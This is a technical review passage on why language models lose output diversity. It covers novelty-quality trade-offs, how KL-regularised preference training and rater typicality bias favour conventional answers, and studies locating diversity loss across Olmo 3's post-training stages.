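Nakajima and colleagues suggest that scale, instruction tuning and safety training push models towards predictable answers. They present this as a hypothesis because they compared different models, not the same model before and after training. In the comparison of five base models with their tuned versions described earlier, tuning raised the average DAT score, which gives some reason to doubt the hypothesis. However, that test had no cue.

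Some of the trade-off is also built into the CDAT, because words that are all close to the cue cannot all be far from each other. The test scores seven words from each list. If their average cosine similarity to the cue is *c* (and *c* is positive), their average similarity to each other is at least (7*c*² − 1)/6. Novelty on the test's scale cannot exceed 87.5 when *c* is 0.5, or 59.5 when *c* is 0.7. No training method could exceed these limits, but models may fall well short of them, in which case they could improve on both measures.

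### A product in practice: quality in the tail

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, start from the product formula:

creativity(*x*, *y*) = novelty(*x*, *y*) × quality(*x*, *y*),

where *x* is a prompt and *y* an answer. To score a model on a whole benchmark, they give each prompt a novelty score *S*(*x*) and average *S*(*x*) × *q*(*x*) over the prompts, where *q*(*x*) is the expected quality of the model's answer. The same gain in quality therefore counts for more on an unusual prompt than on a common one.

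Suppose a benchmark has two prompts, with novelty 0.9 and 0.3. One model's answers score 0.5 for quality on the more novel prompt and 0.9 on the other, while a second model's answers score 0.7 on both. Both models have an average quality of 0.7, but the first has a creativity score of 0.36 and the second has 0.42.

A simpler measure, q@Tail(α), is a model's average quality on the most novel fraction α of the prompts. The two models score 0.5 and 0.7 on the most novel half (α = 0.5).

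Wang and colleagues calculate *S*(*x*) from the share of four-word sequences, in a prompt and in the answers of all the models tested, that never occur in a large training corpus called the Pile. Because they average over all the models' answers, a model gains almost nothing by writing gibberish, but it also gets almost no credit for being the only one with a new idea. The tail score measures how well a model handles requests that tend to draw unusual wording, not how unusual its own answers are.

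The evaluation covered 26 open-weight models on 15 benchmarks. Rankings based on the more novel prompts agreed better with people's votes on creative writing than those based on the less novel ones. The measure was also applied to a range of methods for making models more creative, most of which raised novelty without consistently improving quality in the tail. The writing scores came from a reward model, which may undervalue unusual answers, so the methods could be somewhat better than they appear.

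### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Lav Varshney's *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019) studies how novel the output of even the best possible system could be at a given level of quality. An earlier set of slides, Varshney (2017), in *On Data-Driven Creativity*, lays out the assumptions. An artefact is an unordered set of components from a known list, much as one might describe a dish by its ingredients. The known set Θ contains the artefacts that already exist. Each artefact *a* has a quality *q*(*a*) and a novelty *s*(*a*, Θ), measured by Bayesian surprise, which is how much the artefact changes an observer's beliefs about the domain. A creative system is a probability distribution *P* over artefacts. The limit is then

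S(Q) = max E[*s*(*A*, Θ)], over all *P* for which E[*q*(*A*)] ≥ Q.

S(Q) is the highest average novelty that any system can reach while keeping its average quality at Q or above. Raising Q can only rule out systems, so S(Q) never rises as Q increases, whichever novelty and quality scores are used. When novelty is measured as Bayesian surprise, its average equals the mutual information between the artefact and the known set. S(Q) then takes the form of Shannon's capacity-cost function, which gives the most information a communication channel can carry at a given average cost.

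The quality floor applies to the average across outputs, while a gate applies to each output. With an average floor of 0.8 and conformity as the measure of quality, a system could write sonnet B two-thirds of the time and sonnet C the rest, for an average novelty of 0.63. A gate at 0.8 allows only B, with a novelty of 0.5. The mixture would suit a reader who wants many poems, but not a chemist whose rule is the valence of carbon, because a third of the outputs would break that rule. Varshney also gives a version in which the floor applies to the probability of exceeding a quality threshold.

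The theorem's curve can be level over part of its range, because raising the quality floor does not reduce the achievable novelty if the most novel artefacts available already meet the higher floor. The theorem also does not imply that any existing system is close to the curve. The limit depends on how mature the domain is. Once people have made a great many artefacts, one more changes an observer's beliefs very little, which Varshney compares to running out of low-hanging fruit. The theorem does not cover a wholly new component, because its surprise would be infinite. The slides raise the possibility that such components lead to Boden's transformational creativity.

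Varshney and Varshney (2023), in *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI*, apply the result to safety, which they treat as a constraint on artefacts. The constraint shrinks the range of achievable combinations of novelty and quality, and so makes creativity harder. The paper is very short and reports no experiment. Its conclusion holds only when the constraint forbids some artefacts that the best system would have used. For example, someone who prefers sonnet C loses nothing if a rule forbids D and E. Varshney and Varshney also think the conflict is mild in practice, because applications that need safety, such as writing boilerplate, tend not to need creativity. Drug design seems to be an important exception.

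### Moving along the frontier and moving the frontier

Choosing sonnet C over sonnet B gains 0.4 in novelty and loses 0.3 in conformity. This is a move along the Pareto front, also called the frontier. If a better model writes a sonnet G that scores 0.9 on both measures, the frontier itself moves. G matches B in conformity and C in novelty, and scores much higher than each on the other measure. Choosing G over B therefore gains novelty without losing conformity.

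Hypervolume is one way to tell the two kinds of change apart. With two scores, it is the area of all score pairs that at least one option equals or beats on both scores. The original five sonnets cover an area of 0.71, and adding G raises it to 0.83. Choosing C instead of B does not change the area.

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) used this measure to evaluate a method for making models more original. The method finds the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that matter most for prompts such as "Surprise me" but not for prompts such as "Be precise", and enlarges them. The researchers applied it to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and recruited 720 people to rate the models' answers on two tasks, with different kinds of steering or none. One task was to think of unusual uses for common objects.

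Even before the intervention, the more original uses tended to be less useful. Utility had a correlation of −0.49 with originality and −0.64 with surprise. Enlarging the weights raised originality by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and surprise by 0.43, but lowered utility. One of the top-rated answers proposed hollowing out a book to make a giant marimba. Raters scored it well above their own averages for originality and surprise, but below average for utility.

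The correlation of −0.49 between originality and utility is not strong evidence that the trade-off is unavoidable. Originality accounts for about 24% of the variation in utility, so many answers could still do well on both. The correlation also describes the output of six fairly small models, whereas Varshney's limit concerns the best possible system. The task probably encourages the trade-off too, because it asks for uses other than the one the object was made for.

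The hypervolume was 15.2% larger with the method than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The method may have moved the frontier, but its clearest effect was to trade utility for originality. The altered models' accuracy on a standard knowledge exam also fell by about 3 percentage points. When Schapiro and colleagues tried to leave the weights that mattered for the exam unchanged, accuracy fell slightly further.

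### Can constraints make work more surprising?

Zou and Xu (2026) argue in *Calibrated Surprise* that a writer can be surprising without giving up correctness. In their view, excellent writers make choices that readers would not have predicted but that fit everything about the story. They regard a surprising choice that doesn't fit as noise, and a predictable one as formulaic even when it fits.

In their example, from the film *L.A. Confidential*, two detectives are investigating a ring of prostitutes who have had surgery to look like film stars. One detective, Ed, insults a woman in a bar because he takes her for one of the prostitutes, but she is the real star. The mistake surprises the audience, yet the film has prepared for it. Ed knows nothing about Hollywood, and his partner, who recognises the actress, enjoys drama too much to warn him.

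Zou and Xu express the idea as mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

X is the writer's choice and Y is the full set of constraints on it, such as character, plot, diction and theme. H(X) is the uncertainty about the choice before taking the constraints into account, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. I(X; Y) is the difference between the two. If eight endings to a story seem equally likely, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. I(X; Y) is then 3 bits if the constraints leave only one ending possible, and 1 bit if they leave four. Random syllables would score badly because the constraints don't reduce the uncertainty about them.

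Zou and Xu go further and argue that tight constraints automatically make a choice surprising. The formula does not imply this, because tightening the constraints lowers H(X | Y) but leaves H(X) unchanged. If readers were already almost certain of one ending, and the constraints require that ending, both quantities are close to zero and nobody is surprised. They would probably reply that such a story fails some other constraint, such as depth of character, and that only work meeting every constraint is sure to avoid mediocrity. That reply makes the claim hard to test, because a critic can always find some constraint that a dull story failed to meet.

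One experiment used a small language model to estimate I(X; Y) for 20 pairs of literary passages, each made up of a good passage and a deliberately worsened version. The good passage scored higher in all 20 pairs. This is encouraging, but a better test would compare good passages with competent but dull ones.

The weaker claim, that constraints *can* lead to more surprising work, is more plausible. Wang and colleagues associate added restrictions with more novel wording in both prompts and answers. Varshney and Varshney mention that people are often more creative under constraints, and they see no contradiction because their limit describes an optimal system, which people are not. A language model that nearly always compares time to a river isn't optimal either. Banning rivers can't improve the best possible metaphor, but it forces the model to try something else, and if the new metaphor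 is just as apt, the model has gained novelty without losing anything.

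## Why preference training favours the conventional answer

A language model that nearly always compares time to a river could have learned this from its training text or from the people who rated its answers. Preference training combines the two influences in one objective. The best possible solution to that objective has a simple formula, which shows how a mild preference for the river comparison can become a near certainty.

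### The objective and its solution

In the classic form of preference training, a reward model gives each answer *y* a reward *r*(*y*), and the difference between two rewards determines how often raters should prefer the first answer:

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)])).

Equal rewards mean that raters split evenly. A gap of 0.1 means that about 52.5% of them prefer the first answer.

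Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model π to maximise

J(π) = E[*r*(*y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is the KL penalty, where π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) over the model's own answers, so it grows when the model favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), the penalty is meant to keep the model's language from drifting, stop training from exploiting flaws in the reward, and preserve the model's earlier abilities.

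The model that maximises this objective is

π*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for *r*(*y*) and put the result back into the objective. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference" because it shifts the reference model's probabilities towards answers with high rewards. DPO, the method used for Olmo 3, has the same ideal solution but does not use a separate reward model.

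### Two equally good metaphors

Suppose the reference model compares time to a river with probability 0.4 and to a pickpocket with probability 0.1. Its other answers are all bad. Dividing one metaphor's probability under π* by the other's removes Z:

π*(river) / π*(pickpocket) = (0.4 / 0.1) · exp([*r*(river) − *r*(pickpocket)] / β).

If the two metaphors have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays at 4 to 1, whatever the value of β. Training may get rid of the bad answers, in which case the river rises to 80% and the pickpocket to 20%, but it never makes the pickpocket more common relative to the river. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that equal rewards are standard when a verifier gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. A correct but unusual proof then keeps whatever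 disadvantage it had in the reference model. (Their remedy is to raise the rewards of good answers that the reference model rarely gives.)

If the rewards differ even slightly, the ratio can change enormously, because the gap sits inside an exponential and β is usually small.

| β | Equal rewards | River ahead by 0.1 | Pickpocket ahead by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |
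| 0.1 | 4 to 1 | 10.9 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 4 to 1 | 88,000 to 1 | 1 to 5,500 |

With β at 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. Yet in the Bradley–Terry model, the rating formula above, that gap corresponds to raters splitting 52.5% to 47.5%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with β at 0.001, where the same gap makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that started out equally likely.

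The last column of the table shows that the objective does not rule out unusual answers. The pickpocket answer becomes as likely as the river answer if its reward is higher by β log 4, which is only 0.014 when β is 0.01. A small β reduces the influence of the reference model but makes the outcome depend on tiny differences in reward. Whether this favours the conventional answer depends on which kind of answer tends to receive the higher reward.

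GX-Chen and colleagues also tried a task with two equally good answers. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce 1 or 2 at random, and gave it full reward for either number in the right format. All but one of the runs with the ordinary KL penalty ended with the model producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

This loss of variety is greater than the formula predicts. The ideal solution would keep both numbers in the reference model's proportions and would never favour 2, but a few runs apparently did. Something in training must be adding to the loss of variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes, even when others are about as good.

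### When raters disagree

Slocum and colleagues apply the same formula to divided opinion. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% the other, and the reference model gives both equally often. Training raises the raters' 4-to-1 odds to the power 1/β, so with β at 0.1 they become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, and the minority's answer almost disappears. With β at 0.01, even a 51–49 split becomes about 55 to 1.

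The model would reproduce the raters' split if β were 1 and the reference model gave every answer the same probability. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) notes that no real language model spreads probability this evenly, and that replacing the KL divergence with another divergence does not remove the bias that comes from the reference model.

Exaggerating the majority view can be helpful. Raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time in the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement is probably random error. If most raters notice that a step in a proof doesn't follow and the rest miss it, the model should side with the majority every time. But raters who choose the pickpocket over the river may have different taste. The training data record both kinds of disagreement in the same way, so the objective treats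 them alike.

### Does the KL penalty cause the problem?

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty reduces diversity or protects it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the ideal solution does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak because it allows probabilities that are nearly zero. If a model produces one pickpocket metaphor for every 88,000 river metaphors, it meets the guarantee, but almost no user will ever see the pickpocket metaphor.

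Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty. They split it into two parts:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref(*y*)].

H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers, which rises as the model spreads its probability more evenly. The other part is higher when the model gives answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. Because β multiplies both, a developer who raises it to get more variety also strengthens the pull towards the river metaphor. However large β becomes, the ratio between the two metaphors only returns to 4 to 1. Slocum and colleagues therefore propose giving the two parts separate weights.

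The two sides disagree partly because they compare the penalty's effect with different baselines. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the ideal model always gives its highest-reward answer. The penalty preserves more diversity than that, but far less than the raters' opinions would justify. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes the penalty as merely opposing a pressure that comes from the reward. This account seems better for the usual small values of β, though Slocum and colleagues are right that strengthening the penalty is a poor way to get unusual answers.

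The argument applies less directly to some recent training. Lambert reports that the first project to train language models on human preferences adjusted β automatically to keep the KL divergence near a target. Developers later moved to a small fixed β, and many now omit the KL penalty when training models to reason or use tools. GLM-5's developers dropped it "to accelerate RL improvement".

Even with a KL penalty, training may not optimise the stated objective. Shah and colleagues show that GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, usually applies the penalty in a way that gives the wrong gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model). Training also normally stops before it reaches the ideal solution. The formula for π* is therefore best read as the target of training, and actual models can be more or less diverse than it predicts.

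### An early use: teaching a network music theory

Developers used a KL penalty to balance rules against learned habits before they applied it to chatbots. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small neural network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. Its melodies wandered and were usually dull, and 63.3% of its notes belonged to excessively repeated stretches.

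They kept a frozen copy of this network as the reference model and trained another copy to maximise

E[*r*] / *c* − KL(*q* ‖ *p*),

where *q* is the network in training and *p* is the frozen one. Multiplying by *c* gives the same objective as before, with *c* in place of β. The reward came from rules based on a textbook of melodic composition. They included staying in key, starting on the home note, resolving large leaps, repeating short motifs, and not playing the same note too many times. Jaques and colleagues did not regard these rules as complete or strictly necessary for good music. They wanted the rules to correct the network's bad habits while the penalty preserved what it had learned from real songs.

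All three training algorithms tested reduced excessive repetition to almost nothing and raised the share of notes belonging to a motif from 5.9% to between 69% and 76%. In a listening test with 192 ratings, people preferred the melodies from each of the three to those of the original network. A further network, trained on the rules with no penalty, learned to follow them, but the frozen network assigned its notes about the same probability as notes picked at random. That training had largely erased what the network had learned from the songs.

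The same kind of objective that can entrench the river metaphor made these melodies less monotonous, because the reward penalised the reference model's most common habit. The size of each reward also mattered. Repeating a note too often carried a penalty of 100 points, while having a single highest or lowest note added only 3. In the two best versions, the share of melodies with a single highest note fell from 64.7% to below 60%. Jaques and colleagues deliberately chose the balance between rules and learned habits, setting *c* to 0.5 because they thought the results sounded best.

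They also applied the method to molecules, which the network wrote as strings of characters. They rewarded valid strings, ease of synthesis and resemblance to known drugs. The network exploited these rewards in ways such as writing a single nitrogen atom again and again or a very long chain of carbons, so they added penalties for very short strings and long runs of carbon.

The share of valid molecules then rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but the average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The new molecules tended to be simple and rich in carbon. Simple strings are more likely to be valid, and carbon was already common in the reference model's output, so the reward and the penalty both favoured these molecules.

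### Typicality bias

Human raters may also push in the same direction as the reference model, through their typicality bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, build this bias into the reward. Leaving out a noise term, their model is

*r*(*y*) = *r*_true(*y*) + α log π_ref(*y*),

where *r*_true is the answer's real quality and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. The reference model's log-probability serves as the measure of familiarity, because a model trained on a vast amount of text gives high probabilities to the kind of text it has seen often.

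Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal model gives

π*(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)^(1 + α/β) · exp(*r*_true(*y*)/β).

The reference probabilities now count twice, once through the KL penalty and once through the raters. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the power is 3, and the probability ratio between two equally good metaphors rises from 4:1 to 64:1. If there are no other good answers, the pickpocket metaphor would appear about 1.5% of the time, compared with 20% if raters ignored familiarity.

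The pickpocket could still become as probable as the river, but only if its real quality were higher by (α + β) log 4, or about 0.42. Raters who judged quality alone would then prefer it by roughly 60% to 40%. Without typicality bias, lowering β would shrink the required advantage towards zero, but with α at 0.2 it never falls below 0.28.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Then they used two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to measure how familiar each answer was, and estimated how well familiarity predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness rating.

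Familiarity predicted helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 with the Llama model and 0.65 with the GLM model, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Each additional standard deviation of familiarity raised the odds of a response being rated more helpful by 42–47%. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell only to 0.46 and 0.49.

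In a further test on four preference datasets with five other base models, the preferred answer was the more familiar one 54–62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence about human taste, because GPT-4 supplied the judgements for one dataset and another mixed human and automated labels.

It would be a mistake to put 0.57 straight into the formula for π*. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the *average* log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the average multiplied by the number of tokens. If every answer had *T* tokens, the weight on the whole-answer log-probability would be 0.57/*T*. The difference is very large when β is 0.1:

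| Weight used in the formula | Power | River to pickpocket |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57, inserted directly | 6.7 | about 11,000 to 1 |
| 0.057, for answers of 10 tokens | 1.57 | 8.8 to 1 |
| 0.0057, for answers of 100 tokens | 1.06 | 4.3 to 1 |

The HelpSteer result is therefore good evidence that α is positive, but it does not show how much typicality bias contributes to diversity collapse in real models. Zhang and colleagues consider the bias a fundamental cause, and propose prompting the model for several answers with their probabilities.

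### Bias or real preference?

Zhang and colleagues treat the preference for familiar text as a bias, citing findings from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge statements that are easy to read as truer and better. On this account, a rater who chooses the river is responding partly to how easy the phrase is to read, which has little to do with how good it is.

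But familiar text may often really be better. The HelpSteer pairs were matched on correctness, and two correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness or relevance. If clear writing is also more predictable, part of α measures quality that the correctness ratings missed. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell at both extremes of predictability. They had the same problem when they tried to get less predictable stories from Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters. So many were broken that they could not make a clean comparison at equal quality.

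In their main experiment, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training makes a model prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This matters for preference training because developers often use models in place of human raters. They took Zephyr and OLMo-2 at successive stages of training and had each version judge 200 pairs of short stories written by the other model family. Training made the stories that both families wrote more predictable. But when the judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point, according to the researchers' best estimates.

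The experiment used only ten story prompts, so it could not rule out an increase of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most. The OLMo-2 judges slightly favoured predictable stories even before post-training, while the Zephyr judges showed no such preference and, if anything, leaned the other way. These are small models, and their preferences are weak evidence of people's, but the result does make it less likely that post-training inevitably produces a preference for the predictable.

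When asked which text was "more creative", every trained judge failed a basic test of distinguishing a story from the same words in random order. One Zephyr judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. A developer who tried to counter typicality bias by asking such a judge to reward creativity might reward incoherent text instead.

A reward model can also add a bias towards familiar answers that its raters did not have. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model may favour the style of the base model it was built from. If the model being trained shares that base, its usual style could earn extra reward regardless of the answer's quality.

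Even a sincere preference for the river doesn't justify a model that almost never offers anything else. A rater normally sees two answers to a prompt and chooses one. Someone who slightly prefers the river in that comparison may not want it a hundred times in a row, or want everyone else to get it too. The data don't capture the drawbacks of repetition, because no rater sees the model's other answers. Developers could collect that information by showing raters two sets of ten answers and asking which set they prefer.

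## Which training stage narrows the outputs

Researchers first blamed diversity collapse on preference training. In Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher Janus reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer every time to odd questions such as "are bugs real?", while its base model's answers varied. Janus attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic form of preference training, but later corrected the post because OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, as *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* explains, and its outputs collapsed more than those of an RLHF model. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF did reduce the diversity of a model's summaries. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*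 (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) points out that the same study found no meaningful difference in diversity for instruction following.

### Olmo 3 after each stage

The direct way to find which training stage narrows a model's outputs is to measure the same model after each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (April 2026), using 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three versions from each of two lines of post-training, and six "RL-Zero" models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

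The Think line, which reasons at length before answering, began with SFT on about 2.3 million examples that just two other models generated. The Instruct line, which answers directly, started from the Think model after SFT and went through a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

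The 15 tasks included summarisation, coding, mathematics, story writing and questions on contested topics. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt with the same sampling settings. Karouzos and colleagues removed any written reasoning and measured the diversity of the final answers in four ways: distinct n-grams, average embedding distance, the Vendi Score, and a classifier's estimate of how much the answers contradicted one another. The table gives the average embedding distance after each stage as a share of the base model's.

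| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

The Think line lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and almost nothing afterwards. The Instruct line lost 38% at SFT and another 23 percentage points at DPO, so the two lines ended with nearly the same diversity.

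The Instruct line's second round of SFT started from the Think model and raised diversity from 38% of the base model's to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range of sources probably caused the increase. This is plausible, but the two rounds also differed in other ways, such as whether the examples included reasoning, and no experiment varied only the number of sources.

The RL-Zero result is not a strong reason to skip SFT and DPO, because most of these models had not improved much, and training that barely changes a model will also preserve its diversity. These models solved 50–61% of a set of mathematics word problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for the final Think model. A language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

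The four measures did not always agree. On story writing, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final model was using more varied words to tell more similar stories, so the n-gram score alone would have been misleading. The classifier found only slightly less contradiction between the trained models' stories than between the base model's, so the stories still differed in their details.

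Karouzos and colleagues also switched off the Think models' written reasoning to test whether it was narrowing the answers. They report that this recovered no diversity, which is consistent with their figures on most tasks. But on the three summarisation tasks, the average distance between the final model's answers roughly doubled, and on one of them it came close to the base model's. The summaries also became much worse, so switching off the reasoning is a poor remedy. Still, the increase in distance casts some doubt on their conclusion that the loss of diversity lies in the model's weights and not in the way it generates answers.

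### Lost errors and lost alternatives

A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers, and nobody should regret that part of the loss. To separate it from the rest, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks on which a program can check the answers. They measured the average distance between all the answers and then between the correct ones only. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is

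(fall in distance among correct answers) / (fall in distance among all answers).

On HumanEval, a coding test, the distance between all answers fell from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in the final Instruct model, but the distance between working programs fell only from 0.123 to 0.091. About a tenth of the drop was therefore real narrowing, and the rest came from broken programs disappearing.

| Test | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Real narrowing, from these averages | Real narrowing, as reported |
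|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83.4% |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% across mathematics |
| MBPP (coding) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The reported figures mostly fit the averages, but the 38% reported for MBPP does not. The averages give 38% for the other share, the part due to removed errors, so Karouzos and colleagues may have swapped the two. A separate measure, the average structural distance between working programs, also suggests substantial narrowing on MBPP. It fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in the Instruct model and 0.59 in the Think model.

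The high share on IFEval makes sense because its rules are about form. An instruction to write exactly three paragraphs leaves the content open, so the base model's correct answers could differ almost as much as its wrong ones. Training removed much of that variety even though the rules allowed it. Programs that solve the same small coding problem have less room to differ.

The split is only approximate because it requires at least two correct answers to a prompt, and the base model produced fewer correct answers. The base model's correct answers therefore come from a smaller and probably easier set of prompts.

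The distance between all of a model's answers can be misleading. For one RL-Zero model, longer training on code raised the success rate on HumanEval from 2% to 67%, and the distance between all its answers rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439. But the distance between its working programs fell from 0.123 to 0.071.

Narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample many answers and take the most common one. On GSM8K, this method raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, about as high as a single answer from the final Instruct model. It raised the Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, partly because that accuracy was already 93% and partly because 16 nearly identical answers contain little more information than one.

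### When no program can check the answer

Stories have no correct answers, so this method can't divide up their loss of variety. The base model's 16 stories contained an average of 6.9 effective modes, or distinct kinds of story, as measured by the Vendi Score, and both trained lines fell to about 2.6. The trained models also won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model, so some of the lost variety was probably in stories that few people would want to read. But a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged the comparisons, and it compared individual stories, so the win rates don't measure the value of having several good ones to choose from.

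A comparison of two Llama 3 models has the same difficulty. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) used the NoveltyBench procedure to test the 8-billion-parameter base model and its aligned version on open-ended requests. The base model gave an average of 8.13 distinct answers per prompt, compared with 2.58 for the aligned model. The aligned model's average quality score was 7.62, compared with 1.28 for the base model.

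The second ratio means less than it seems to, because NoveltyBench's quality scale starts at 1, not 0. The base model's score of 1.28 is close to the minimum, so most of its answers were probably useless as responses to the request. The aligned model's loss of 5.55 distinct answers is therefore much larger than its loss of distinct *good* answers. The comparison also covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show which stage narrowed the outputs.

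### Preferences already in the base model

A model could also have learned its favourite answers before post-training began. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that post-training mostly reveals them. They first measured four models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. On most of 100 open-ended prompts, the answers already had an average similarity above 0.7 after SFT, and later stages increased it only modestly. (As Schaeffer and colleagues showed, that level alone doesn't prove that the ideas were the same.)

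They then fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on 950 ordinary instruction examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. The metaphors taught the model the format "[topic] is a [image]" without suggesting an image for any of those topics. The fine-tuned model still favoured a particular image for four of the five, including a river for time.

In further runs, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor about each test topic to the training data. The metaphor's image appeared in 48–92% of answers when it was the one the model already favoured, but in only 1–12% when it was the model's sixth most common. Adding a comparison of time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of answers. In a follow-up, however, the model did learn the unlikely image for time when the training data repeated it five to seven times. Their conclusion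 that SFT can amplify an existing preference but not introduce a new one is therefore too strong.

Base models can produce a narrow range of outputs without any fine-tuning. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 produced a wide range of images, from a rubber band to a worm. When Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, 87% of its metaphors used a river. With the same words added, 85% of Olmo 3's metaphors compared time to a thief.

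Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found a similar effect on a wider range of tasks. They measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of next tokens a model chooses between:

B = exp(H/N),

where H is the entropy of the whole output and N is its length in tokens. Alignment reduced B by a factor of two to five overall, and from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of some answers. Giving a base model a short opening in the style of an aligned model also reduced B sharply.

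These results show that a base model can produce the narrow answers, but not where it learned to do so. Modern training data, including Olmo 3's, contain a lot of chatbot-like text. The phrase "Sure! Happy to help." may therefore lead a base model to imitate existing aligned models, including their frequent references to rivers and thieves. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pretraining data directly.

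### Fine-tuning towards human variety

If SFT only revealed existing preferences, more of it should not bring a model closer to the variety of human answers. Skobelev and colleagues found that it can. They measured the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

C = Σ p(*a*)²,

where p(*a*) is the probability of answer *a*. Dividing the model's C by the human C gives a ratio R. A value above 1 means the model is less diverse than people, and a value below 1 means it is more diverse. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, while a model says yes 90% of the time. C is 0.52 for the people and 0.82 for the model, so R is about 1.6.

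Researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with a median R between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four had a median R within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move R further from 1, and one model's median R rose to 2.22 on one survey before it came back down.

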